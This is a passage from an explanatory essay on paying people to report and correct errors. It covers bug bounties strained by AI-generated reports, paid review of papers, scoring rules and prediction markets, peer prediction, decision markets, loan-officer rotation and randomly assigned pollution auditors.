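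The improvement probably owes more to better AI tools than to the end of the bounty. When Stenberg asked other open source projects, dozens had seen the same change, including Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, has long paid bounties. Money doesn't fully explain the earlier flood of reports either. HackerOne's figures showed that while reports to curl rose sharply, reports to other paying projects, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly.

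But paying for reports did seem to cause trouble elsewhere. At Bugcrowd, a platform for paid programmes, submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. Google stopped accepting AI-generated reports in its programme for open source software, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which was funded by donations and had also paid curl's rewards, paused payments because AI was finding flaws faster than open source projects could fix them. This left Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript, unable to pay for reports, according to its announcement *Discontinuing security bug bounties*.

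The shortage of people to fix flaws is harder to solve than the flood of false reports. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. In July, it refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with support contracts, so that its maintainers could rest. According to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*, curl also decided that people should report low- or medium-severity flaws in public from October 26. Public reports let outsiders help with the work, but give attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users install the repair.

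A deposit wouldn't help much here. It would have to exceed 170 to turn away people with a 15% chance of being right, and it would turn away many real discoveries too. Projects in this position should spend their money on repairs, for example by paying maintainers or by rewarding only reports that include a working fix. Paying outsiders to find more flaws that nobody has time to repair could leave users less safe.

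### Whom deposits shut out

Deposits make more sense when most claims are false, but they keep out some people with valid claims. Fifty dollars is a lot of money for a student in a poor country, even if a security company would barely notice it. Some people have no bank card that works abroad. Others can afford to lose the money but dislike the risk, or don't trust the project to judge their claims fairly.

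Deposits especially discourage reports from people who don't want the reward. Suppose a user finds a flaw by chance and would value a thank-you at 20. With no deposit and a cost of 5, that user reports the flaw if the chance of being right is at least 25%. With a deposit of 50, the threshold rises to 55/70, or about 79%. Stenberg rejected an entrance fee partly because it would limit who could report. He also expected international payments, refunds and complaints to create more work for the maintainers.

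Another difficulty is that the project decides which claims are valid, so it would profit from rejecting claims if it kept the deposits. Honest people can also disagree about whether a claim is valid. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug in the way it checked website certificates, but decided that the problem was too unlikely to count as a vulnerability. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the public list of vulnerabilities. MITRE sided with curl in June 2026, more than four months after the appeal. Few people would want to spend that long disputing a deposit of 50.

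Now that many people use the same AI tools, projects can receive reports of the same flaw several days running, as etn.se's *New problem* describes. If five people find a flaw at once and only the first report earns the reward, each can expect a fifth of it on average. Keeping the other four's deposits would punish them for being slow, so a project should refund the deposit of anyone whose report is correct.

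A good record can replace a cash deposit. Node.js now has a requirement based on HackerOne's "Signal", a score that reflects the quality of a person's earlier reports (the notice appears beside Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*). People with good scores already have something to lose by submitting rubbish. However, the requirement shuts out newcomers. A project could let them submit one report for free, but Stenberg says most of curl's reporters are new to the project and many use pseudonyms, so they could easily open another account.

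### Paying scientists to check each other's papers

Researchers gain little by checking other people's published work. The ERROR project (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays reviewers to look for mistakes in highly cited papers. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, co-founded it. Reviewers can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that rises with the seriousness of the errors they find. The fixed fee pays for a careful check even if the paper turns out to be sound. Authors have to agree to the review, and they receive a small fee for cooperating.

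The first review, published in May 2024, covered a 2018 paper on experiments that measure how people stop themselves from acting. Russell Poldrack of Stanford checked a tenth of the studies the paper surveyed and found a coding mistake in a figure, missing studies and wrongly copied numbers. None of these affected the results, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Jan Wessel, the paper's author, then had his trainees recheck all the studies. They found more mistakes but also made new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made an identical error and both missed it. The journal's editor decided that no correction was necessary.

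With 12 more reviews still under way at that stage, ERROR had shown that paid checking can find small mistakes, but not how common serious ones are. The rate of serious errors is hard to learn because ERROR needs authors' consent. An author who receives 250 for taking part, and would lose 5,000 in reputation if the review found a serious error, should agree only if the chance of that is below 5%. The papers that most need checking are therefore the least likely to be checked. Wessel had known Elson since college, and he chose a paper without co-authors so that the review couldn't hurt a former student looking for a job.

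Funders could make consent to a review by ERROR a condition of their grants, and ERROR could choose papers at random. Authors would then have a reason to check their work before publishing it, because they wouldn't know which papers ERROR would choose. Refusing would also look suspicious, whereas today most authors can refuse without anyone noticing.

### Whether payment displaces conscience

Some people report errors because they think it is right, and paying them might weaken this motive. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli students to collect donations for charity. On average, unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels, pairs paid 1% of what they collected raised 154, and pairs paid 10% raised 219. The researchers paid the students from separate funds, so the payments took nothing from the charity.

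Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found a similar pattern when they surveyed more than 2,000 employees for *The Incentives Matrix* (2010). When people considered misconduct seriously wrong, a small reward could make them less willing to report it than no reward. A large reward mattered more when they cared less about the misconduct. The cases were hypothetical, though, so nobody risked a job. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment with real money for *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). They found that rewards clearly increased reporting and did little to displace the desire for other people's approval.

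Displacement is therefore a minor worry for the SEC, because an award on $1 million in collected penalties is at least $100,000. It matters more for bounties of $50 or $100, which may be too little to attract professionals but enough to make a volunteer feel underpaid. The curl project kept receiving good reports after it stopped paying. In September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. But a company that sells AI has its own reasons to show that its tools find bugs, so the report is weak evidence about unpaid volunteers.

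A small payment can also be an honour. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long offered $2.56 to the first person to find each error in his books. Many recipients framed his cheques instead of cashing them.

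## Paying people to improve a shared estimate

A bounty works only for an error that somebody can point to. Suppose a company puts the chance of finishing a factory on time at 60%, and an engineer has good reasons to say 80%. Neither number is plainly a mistake, and even after the deadline nobody can prove who was right. The company can still pay the engineer using a formula that pays the most, on average, for an honest estimate.

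### Scoring a single forecast

If the company pays the engineer 100 times the probability they gave to whatever happened, the engineer has a reason to exaggerate. An engineer who believes an event is 80% likely expects to earn 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 by reporting 80%, but 80 by reporting 100%.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they report the probability they believe. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) gives two standard examples. In both, p is the reported probability and x is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

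quadratic score = 1 − (x − p)²

logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Under the quadratic rule, the engineer's expected score is 0.84 for reporting 80% and 0.80 for reporting either 60% or 100%. The expected loss from misreporting is the square of the distance between the report and the belief. Shading a forecast by five percentage points therefore lowers the expected score by only 0.0025, so a forecaster who wants to please the boss will probably do it unless the company pays a large sum for each point of score.

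### Paying for the change

Scoring everyone separately gets expensive. If 50 engineers know the same fact, the company pays for it 50 times. The economist Robin Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, keeps one public estimate that anyone can change at any time. Whoever changes it later receives the score of the new estimate minus the score of the old one. In the logarithmic version, which he analyses in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), the payments are

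b × ln(new / old) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old)) if it doesn't

where b is a scale that the sponsor chooses. With b at 100, moving the estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 28.8 if the event happens and loses 69.3 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 0.8 expects to gain 0.8 × 28.8 − 0.2 × 69.3, or about 9.2. No other move is worth as much to that person.

| Move from 0.6 to | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average for someone who believes 0.8 |
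|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +15.4 | −28.8 | +6.6 |
| 0.80 | +28.8 | −69.3 | +9.2 |
| 0.90 | +40.5 | −138.6 | +4.7 |
| 0.95 | +46.0 | −207.9 | −4.8 |

Someone who thinks 0.6 is right would expect to lose about 10.5 by moving it to 0.8, and so leaves it alone.

An ordinary betting market needs someone to take the other side of each bet. Here the sponsor always does, so the rule works even with a single participant. In that case it becomes a plain scoring rule, as Hanson points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. But participants have to be able to cover their losses. The engineer needs to put up 69.3 before making the move, and this requirement excludes people who have good information but little money.

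Correcting one's own estimate pays in the same way. Suppose the engineer has moved the estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 and then hears of a strike that makes 0.3 more realistic. The earlier move now has an expected loss of about 40, which the engineer can't undo. But moving the estimate from 0.8 to 0.3 is worth about 58 on average to whoever does it. If the engineer does it, the two moves together are worth 18, the same as going straight from 0.6 to 0.3. If a colleague hears of the strike and makes the correction first, the colleague gets the 58 and the engineer keeps the loss. The engineer therefore has a reason to admit the mistake quickly, even if nobody has promised leniency.

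Concern for reputation can still discourage corrections. If reversing would cost the engineer 70 in future earnings, the correction pays off for them only if the sponsor raises the scale above about 120. Letting people trade under pseudonyms would cost the sponsor less.

The sponsor's total cost is limited because each participant's score is subtracted from the next participant's payment, so the total is the score of the final estimate minus the score of the first. If the estimate starts at 0.5 and the scale is 100, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2 = 69.3, however many people take part. If it starts at 0.6, the maximum loss is 91.6, which occurs when participants correctly rule the event out. The sponsor makes money if the final estimate scores worse than the first.

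The scale also determines how hard people look for errors. Suppose some research would move the engineer's belief from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances. At a scale of 100, the findings are worth about 8.6 on average, so the engineer does the research only if it costs less than that. Doubling the scale doubles this figure. The LessWrong forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests that sponsors might lower the scale once important facts become public, since they no longer need to pay for those facts.

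Some companies have run prediction markets among their own staff, though not all used Hanson's rule. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets' forecasts had an average squared error as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' experts, even though the prizes were small and few people traded in some of the markets. Prices at Google were too optimistic, however.

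### Waiting and bluffing

The calculations above assume that each participant thinks only about the current move. A participant who can move again may do better by hiding what they know, or by misleading the others and then correcting them.

Conitzer describes two traders whose information is almost useless until they combine it. To illustrate his example, suppose two contractors each make half of a joint, and the halves fit only if both used the same units. Alice knows whether the first contractor used metric units, and Bob knows the same about the second. Everybody else thinks the first contractor was equally likely to use metric or inches, and that the second had a 51% chance of using metric. The shared estimate of the probability that the halves fit starts at 0.5, and the sponsor keeps it between 0.01 and 0.99.

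Alice's honest estimate is 0.51 if she knows her contractor used metric and 0.49 if she knows it used inches. Moving the shared estimate to either number earns her only about 0.02 on average, but Bob can infer her contractor's units from the move. He then knows whether the halves fit and earns about 68.

Alice can earn much more by moving the estimate the wrong way. Bob draws the wrong conclusion from her move and pushes the estimate to the wrong extreme. Alice can then infer which units his contractor used, so she moves the estimate to the other extreme and earns about 460, while Bob loses about 390. The sponsor still pays no more than 69, but anyone who relies on the estimate while it is badly wrong might order the wrong part.

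The bluff fails if Bob thinks Alice is as likely to mislead him as to inform him, because he then ignores her move and she gives up a little money for nothing. It also fails if each person can move only once, because Alice then can't profit from Bob's mistake.

Delay is harder to prevent. In this example, the second person to move the estimate earns over 3,000 times as much as the first. If people's beliefs about both contractors leaned slightly one way, Alice and Bob would each want the other to go first, and the estimate could stay at 0.5 until the deadline. When their information overlaps, each wants to go first. If two people both know that an estimate of 0.6 should be 0.8, the first to move it earns 9.2 and the second earns nothing.

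Yiling Chen and colleagues made this distinction precise in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010). If traders' clues are related only through the outcome, as when two inspectors separately test the same part, betting honestly and at once is the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. If the clues are independent of each other, like the two contractors' units, honest betting isn't an equilibrium. They suggest shrinking the payments for later moves, so that traders earn less by waiting. Companies should probably take the problem seriously, because a market would be most useful for combining the knowledge of departments that each know a different part of the answer.

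### Letting workers revise their answers

Market scoring rules need an outcome that everyone eventually sees, but an employer who pays people online to label thousands of photographs knows the right label for only a few. In *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, Shah and Zhou (2016) designed payments that encourage such workers to fix their own mistakes.

Each worker first answers a set of questions, each with two possible answers. If an answer differs from a reference answer, which might come from other workers or a computer program, the worker sees the reference answer and may switch to it. Pay depends on a few "gold standard" questions, scattered among the rest, whose answers the employer already knows.

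If the employer paid only for final answers, workers could click at random and then copy the reference, and if it paid only for first answers, they would have no reason to fix mistakes. Paying for both, but more for a correct first answer, addresses both problems. In a simplified version, a correct first answer that the worker keeps earns 10, a correct answer after switching earns 5, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A worker who thinks the reference is right with probability q expects to earn 5 × q from switching and 10 × (1 − q) from staying, so switching earns more on average only if q is above two-thirds. Workers will therefore switch when they notice that they clicked the wrong button, but not when they have only a vague doubt.

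If the reference is right 80% of the time, a worker who clicks at random and then always copies the reference averages 6 points per question. A careful worker who gets 75% right at first and fixes every mistake the reference reveals averages 8.5. That gap is small for so much more work, and multiplying the scores instead of adding them helps widen it.

*Double or Nothing* presents this idea for a simpler task in which workers may skip questions. A worker who gets any checked question wrong receives nothing. Otherwise the pay is

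κ × (1 / T)^C

where κ is a small fixed sum, T is the confidence the employer wants and C is the number of correct answers. Answering a question instead of skipping it multiplies expected pay by q / T, so it pays only if the worker's confidence q exceeds T. The two-stage payments also multiply, according to Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Millionaire*. If we multiply the scores in the simplified rule over five checked questions, the careful worker averages 44% of the maximum pay and the random clicker 8%.

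The employer wants workers to start with whichever answer they think more likely, and later to switch to the reference answer only if their confidence in it is above a threshold T. Shah and Zhou prove that no payment rule can guarantee both if T is above one-half, according to the published referee reviews from the machine learning conference ICML.

The simplified rule shows why. Suppose a worker is 51% sure that the answer is A. The worker also knows that the reference answer is A only 20% of the time, but is always right when it is A. Answering A and sticking to it earns 5.1 on average. Answering B and switching if the reference answer is A earns 5.9, so the worker starts with the answer they think less likely.

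Shah and Zhou's solution is to require honesty in the first stage only from workers whose confidence exceeds one-half by some margin, which depends on T. Infinitely many payment rules then work. They add a "no free lunch" condition, which gives no pay to anyone who answers arbitrarily and then copies the reference. Exactly one rule meets this condition with the smallest possible margin, and no rule meets a stricter version of it. In their reply to ICML, Shah and Zhou say that these guarantees hold for any reference, though no mechanism can control what workers do when their confidence is close to one-half.

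A guarantee of honesty doesn't mean the labels will be better. In the paper's simulations, five workers who could revise their answers outperformed nine who couldn't. But as one referee complained, the simulations assumed that revising would reduce errors by a certain amount. They also didn't use the proposed payments.

*An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction* (Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues, 2018) tested the two stages on workers in Japan, who earned about $1 for the whole job. In the first experiment, 196 people identified birds from photographs. Accuracy rose in the second stage for those who saw answers from high-scoring workers, but not for those who only reviewed their own. In the second experiment, 191 people matched paintings to four artists. Accuracy rose for those who saw the correct answer and didn't change for those who saw a random one.

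The first of these gains doesn't seem to be mere copying. Workers began the painting task with about 36% of answers right, and blindly copying random answers would have pulled them down towards 25%, which didn't happen. Workers who had seen good references also became slightly better at identifying new birds. Flat pay was enough to get people to reconsider, at least in a short task with nothing to gain by cheating. Nobody in these experiments received Shah and Zhou's payments, so it is unclear how much the payments would add.

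### When nobody learns the truth

When the principal has no known answers, it can use peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's reports on the same thing. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) explains the method with the example of a customer rating a plumber.

Customers believe there is an 80% chance that the plumber is good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones satisfy 15%. A customer who gets good service therefore thinks the next customer has an 87% chance of getting it too, while one who gets bad service puts that chance at 39%. The website pays a customer only if their report matches another customer's. It pays $1.54 if both report good service and $2.62 if both report bad service.

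| What the customer experienced | Average pay for reporting "good" | Average pay for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad service | $0.60 | $1.60 |

If other customers are honest, honesty pays $1 more than lying in both cases. A matching bad report pays more than a matching good one because bad reports match less often. If both paid the same, a dissatisfied customer would still report bad service in this example, but one who was 95% sure that the plumber was good would report good service, as most customers do.

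But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always reports bad service, every report matches and each customer gets $2.62, compared with about $1.41 on average if everyone is honest. If everyone always reports good service, each gets $1.54. Either way, the website pays more and learns nothing. Jurca and Faltings had shown earlier that every scheme which compares one yes-or-no report with a single other report has a dishonest equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

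They fix it by comparing each report with at least four others and paying the most when all but one agree. Even good plumbers sometimes disappoint, so honest reports will often include one exception, while customers who all say the same thing never produce one. This protects against several kinds of collusion, but not against one person who controls all the accounts, because that person can fake the exception too.

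A different approach compares reports across several tasks. It pays two people based on how often they agree about the same plumber, minus how often they agree about different plumbers. In the example, honest customers agree about the same plumber 80.5% of the time and about different ones 62.5% of the time, a difference of 18 percentage points. People who always give the same report agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

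Many of these schemes require the principal to know beforehand what people believe, which it rarely does. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the principal starts without this knowledge and learns it over many rounds. The principal first pays enough to make honesty the best choice under a wide range of possible beliefs, then cuts the payments as its estimates improve. The total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average overpayment per round falls to about a tenth. But the paper assumes that people care only about the current round. Someone who looks further ahead might distort early reports to keep later payments high.

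Han and colleagues also describe progress on other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a scheme that still rewards honest reports when people don't value money in proportion to its amount, as when a worker needs to reach a target to get a bonus. But if everybody swaps the labels, calling good service bad and bad service good, their reports match just as well as honest ones, and this problem can't be solved without outside knowledge.

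Language models make another kind of collusion possible. Workers who all ask the same model will agree without doing any work or contacting each other. Their answers will also vary sensibly from task to task, so subtracting chance agreement doesn't catch them. For this reason, research in 2026 has turned to audits, combined with payments that keep people making some effort however accurate the AI is. Peer prediction therefore looks most useful for reducing the number of audits a principal needs, and rather risky as a replacement for all of them.

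### When the forecast decides what happens

Companies and governments usually want forecasts to help them make decisions. In a decision market, which Hanson proposed in 1999, participants estimate how well each option would turn out, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the best estimate. Nobody finds out how the other options would have turned out, so the organiser cancels all bets on them.

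This can reward people for causing a bad decision. Suppose a company will choose between two suppliers. The market correctly gives the first an 80% chance of delivering on time and gives the second 30%, but a trader knows that the second's true chance is 70%. Correcting only that estimate would earn the trader nothing, since the company would still choose the first supplier. But if the trader also pushes the first supplier's estimate down to 65%, the company chooses the second, which is worse. The bet on the first supplier is then void and costs the trader nothing, while the bet on the second is worth about 34 on average at a scale of 100.

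Another group led by Yiling Chen worked out a fix in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The principal chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and divides each payment by the chance its option had of being chosen. Suppose the company takes the market's favourite 90% of the time and the other supplier 10% of the time. It multiplies payments on the less favoured supplier by 10, so improving that estimate is worth 0.1 × 10 × 34 = 34 on average, whichever supplier is the favourite. A trader who pushes the first supplier's estimate down to 0.65 now loses 5.4 on average and gains nothing in return. Chen and colleagues show that honest forecasting is guaranteed only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

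This method has three drawbacks. First, the company sometimes takes the worse option. Here that lowers its overall chance of on-time delivery only from 80% to 79%, but it could be disastrous if one option were dangerous. Second, payments become much larger. The trader who moves the estimate for the second supplier from 0.3 to 0.7 wins or loses about 847 if the company picks that supplier on a 10% chance, and few employees could cover that loss. Lowering the chance to 1% makes bad choices rarer but raises the sum to about 8,470. Third, the company has to follow the draw even when it selects the option that everyone thinks is worse. If a manager quietly draws again, the original problem returns.

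Even honest estimates can mislead if the decision-maker knows something that the traders don't. Suppose half of a firm's projects are healthy and half are in trouble. An outside review raises a healthy project's chance of success from 70% to 80% and a troubled project's from 30% to 40%. Only the board knows which projects are which, and it orders reviews only for the troubled ones. Traders will correctly estimate that reviewed projects succeed 40% of the time and other projects 70%. Anyone who takes the difference to be the effect of a review will conclude that reviews are harmful.

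Random choice also solves this, because when the firm chooses projects for review by lottery, the reviewed projects succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%. Hanson has argued that the bias is small if the people who decide can also trade, or if they reveal what they know before the market closes. That seems right when the market price alone determines the decision, but boards rarely give up all their discretion.

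Hanson would extend decision markets to government, a system he calls futarchy. Voters' representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy whenever market prices implied that welfare would be higher with it than without it. He argues that democracies often adopt policies that informed people know will fail, and that nobody earns much by proving it. Under futarchy, anyone who spotted a failing policy could profit by moving the market's estimate, and the politician who introduced it could do little to keep it in place. Hanson also argues that rich manipulators would mostly attract better-informed traders who want their money. In an experiment he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006), traders with a reason to distort prices didn't make them less accurate.

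But the logarithmic rule pays very little for small corrections. Suppose a policy would raise the chance of meeting a national target from 50% to 50.5%, which might be worth billions. At a scale of 100, a trader who reveals this earns 0.005 on average. To raise that average to 50, the sponsor would need a scale of a million and could lose 693,000 on that question. Many policies also take decades to show results, and few traders want to tie up money for that long. The welfare measure would leave out things people care about, and officials would learn how to influence it.

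Public acceptance is another obstacle. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a market on political events in the Middle East, which Hanson had helped to design, a day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, has governed itself with decision markets since late 2023. But it judges proposals by the price of its own token, which traders can see every minute, whereas governments have no measure of success that quick.

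Decision markets seem better suited to firms that make many similar choices, such as which suppliers to use or which designs to test. Such firms learn the results soon, and an occasional random choice does them little harm. A government can't reasonably use a lottery to choose a pension system or decide whether to go to war, so it couldn't use random choices to repair a decision market on such questions.

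## Keeping inspectors honest and attentive

A lighter penalty for confessing gives people little reason to confess unless somebody finds the errors they hide. The person checking is usually an inspector, an auditor or a manager, who also has incentives and may have reasons to ignore errors. Some checkers have a stake in the result, and some who don't find errors so rarely that they stop looking.

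### Loan officers who grade their own loans

A bank's loan officer often recommends how much to lend to a firm and then reports on whether the firm is likely to repay. An unfavorable report suggests that the recommendation was a mistake. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied how this affected officers' reports at a multinational bank in Argentina, using records on 1,248 small and medium-sized firms and 100 loan officers.

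Every month, the officers rated each firm's risk as 1, 2 or 3, with 1 the safest. (Ratings of 4 and 5 were compulsory for firms already in default.) The bank recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years. In the first two and a half years, fewer than 5% of officers' relationships with firms ended in any given month, but of those that reached their 34th month, 58% ended within the next three months. Officers could therefore anticipate a handover, and its likely date depended on when they had taken on the firm, not on how the firm was currently doing.

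This let the researchers separate the effect of an approaching handover from changes in the firms themselves. They also compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms in the same month. At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, a firm rated 2 was about 20 percentage points more likely to default in the next 12 months than a firm rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the difference had disappeared, so the bank could learn nothing from its officers' ratings that it couldn't learn from its competitors'. By the end of the third year, with a handover close, the difference was 28 points. Officers had been giving risky firms good ratings, then downgrading them shortly before someone else was due to take over.

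The pattern was the same for firms that the bank never reassigned, so the threat of a handover was enough to change the ratings. A second rating, which a computer calculated from firms' accounts and repayment records, showed no such pattern. Officers who were just getting to know their firms would have produced steadily better ratings, instead of ratings that got worse and then recovered. The bank also seems to have used the better information, since in the third year it lent more to these firms and its lending followed the ratings more closely.

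The researchers couldn't see what officers earned, so they measured careers by how many firms the bank later gave each officer to manage. Downgrading a firm in the six months before a likely handover cut that number by about 14%. If the officer kept quiet and a successor downgraded the firm, the number fell by about 28%. Other estimates show a larger gap, and Hertzberg and colleagues put the damage from exposure by a successor at two to four times the damage from admitting the problem. These figures come from a working paper, but the article published two years later, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), *Information and incentives inside the firm*, draws the same conclusion. A new officer who downgraded a firm soon after taking over lost nothing, because somebody else had made the loan.

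With a loss of 14% for admitting a bad loan and 28% for having a successor expose it, an officer does better to report the loan if the chance of exposure is at least even. If exposure is four times as damaging as admission, a one-in-four chance is enough. Earlier in the relationship, a handover is unlikely and the firm may recover, so the officer has reason to wait. The oldest quarter of officers didn't change their ratings as a handover approached, which fits the theory that people with established reputations lose little by admitting mistakes.

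### When a successor can't check

A successor is a threat only if they can prove that something was wrong. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied a state-owned bank in India that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The loans were for crops, and the farmers kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so an officer had to judge from conversation and local knowledge who was likely to repay. Each loan was due in a single payment after 12 months, so the bank got no early sign of trouble.

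Rotation made lending worse in this case. Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected term were 10% more likely to default than their earlier loans, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

The problem is that two officers share responsibility for one loan. Suppose an officer counts the effort of careful screening as a loss of 3, and the damage to their reputation from a default as a loss of 5. If careful screening prevents the default, an officer who will still be there when the loan falls due will screen carefully. But if the bank can't tell whether poor screening or poor collection caused a default, it may split the blame. An officer who will have left by then risks losing only 2.5, which is less than the effort of screening carefully, so they don't do it. The successor has the same reason not to work hard at collecting the money.

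Loans made late in an officer's expected term did worse even when the officer unexpectedly stayed, which suggests that officers had chosen those borrowers less carefully. Handovers can also harm lending by breaking up relationships with borrowers or because new officers need time to learn, but they can't explain this result. The bank's one piece of hard evidence about previous borrowers was whether they had repaid, and officers near the end of their term were less likely to lend to those who had defaulted. Rotation therefore seems to have kept officers honest about facts a successor could look up, but made them less careful about what a successor couldn't check.

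Rotation also wastes knowledge. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025), a Central Bank of Brazil paper, finds that high staff turnover makes banks worse at producing information and increases their risk, especially when they lose experienced people. Planned rotation probably does less damage, because people who quit take their knowledge out of the bank altogether.

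Making the date of a handover less predictable might preserve more of the benefit. The Argentine officers gave honest ratings even to firms they ended up keeping, so a bank could reassign fewer firms, chosen at random. In India, among the loans that changed hands, those from officers who left early defaulted less than those from officers who completed their term. Bhowal and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because they don't know why the bank moved some officers early. The chance of a handover also has to be high enough, since the Argentine officers faced a small chance of one every month from the start and still hid bad news for two years.

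### Who should pay the checker

An outside auditor has no past decisions to defend, but may still want to please whoever pays the fee. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants in the most polluting industries have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the next time. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than the likely cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

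Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
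- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys show how auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

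| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

At plants that hired their own auditor, auditors reported 7% of these readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and may have run cleaner that day, but this wouldn't easily explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

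Across all pollutants, auditors at these plants falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit companies worked under both sets of rules at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each company's reports under one set with its reports under the other, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

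Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These had the most to lose from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. In a state with a less strict regulator, honest audits might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution much.

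The experiment introduced the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed, but the money alone doesn't explain the results. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making them up. In the second year, an honest auditor in the top half kept 52,500 − 26,000 = 26,500 rupees, while one who invented everything and came last kept 35,000. Inventing the readings still paid 8,500 rupees more, so an auditor had a financial reason to be honest only if he feared losing future work. That fear was reasonable, because if each plant had a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor with ten plants had an 89% chance of at least one.

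Inspecting more often does not make up for dishonest inspections. The same researchers also had the regulator roughly double its own inspections of some plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that this barely changed average pollution. The regulator had already been concentrating on the plants it suspected most, so many of the extra visits went to plants that polluted less.

In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL, the research network that Duflo co-founded. This is the easiest part of the package to adopt, but Duflo and colleagues had warned that random assignment wouldn't be enough if fees didn't cover the cost of an audit. There doesn't seem to be a follow-up study of whether auditors kept reporting honestly after the experiment's funding ended.

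In much of the world, companies still choose and pay their own checkers, including financial auditors and credit rating agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies disagreed more about the same company when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Charging investors removes this conflict of interest, but investors who haven't paid can often find out the rating anyway, so the agency may struggle to cover its costs. A compulsory levy on all audited companies avoids both problems as long as no company can influence who audits it. Whoever assigns the auditors then needs oversight, because a regulator that wants its industry to look clean could favour lenient ones. Assigning auditors at random guards against influence from both the companies and the regulator.

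### When errors are too rare to look for

An honest checker may still not bother to check. Suppose a check costs 1, finding an error earns 50 and 0.5% of items contain an error. A check then earns 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 on average, less than it costs, so nobody checks. The incentive weakens further as workers make fewer errors, because checkers have less to find. Once workers realise that nobody is checking, they may become careless again.

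Checking an item is worthwhile for a checker only if the reward times the chance of finding an error covers the cost of the check. If a check costs 1 and the reward is 50, at least 2% of items have to contain errors. If only 0.5% do, the principal can secretly plant errors in another 1.5% and pay the same reward for finding them. If checkers can't tell which errors are planted, they have to look for all of them.

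The principal could instead raise the reward to 200 for the same average cost of 1 per item, but this works less well if real errors become rarer.

| Scheme | Average earnings from a check, real error rate 0.5% | Average earnings from a check, real error rate 0.1% |
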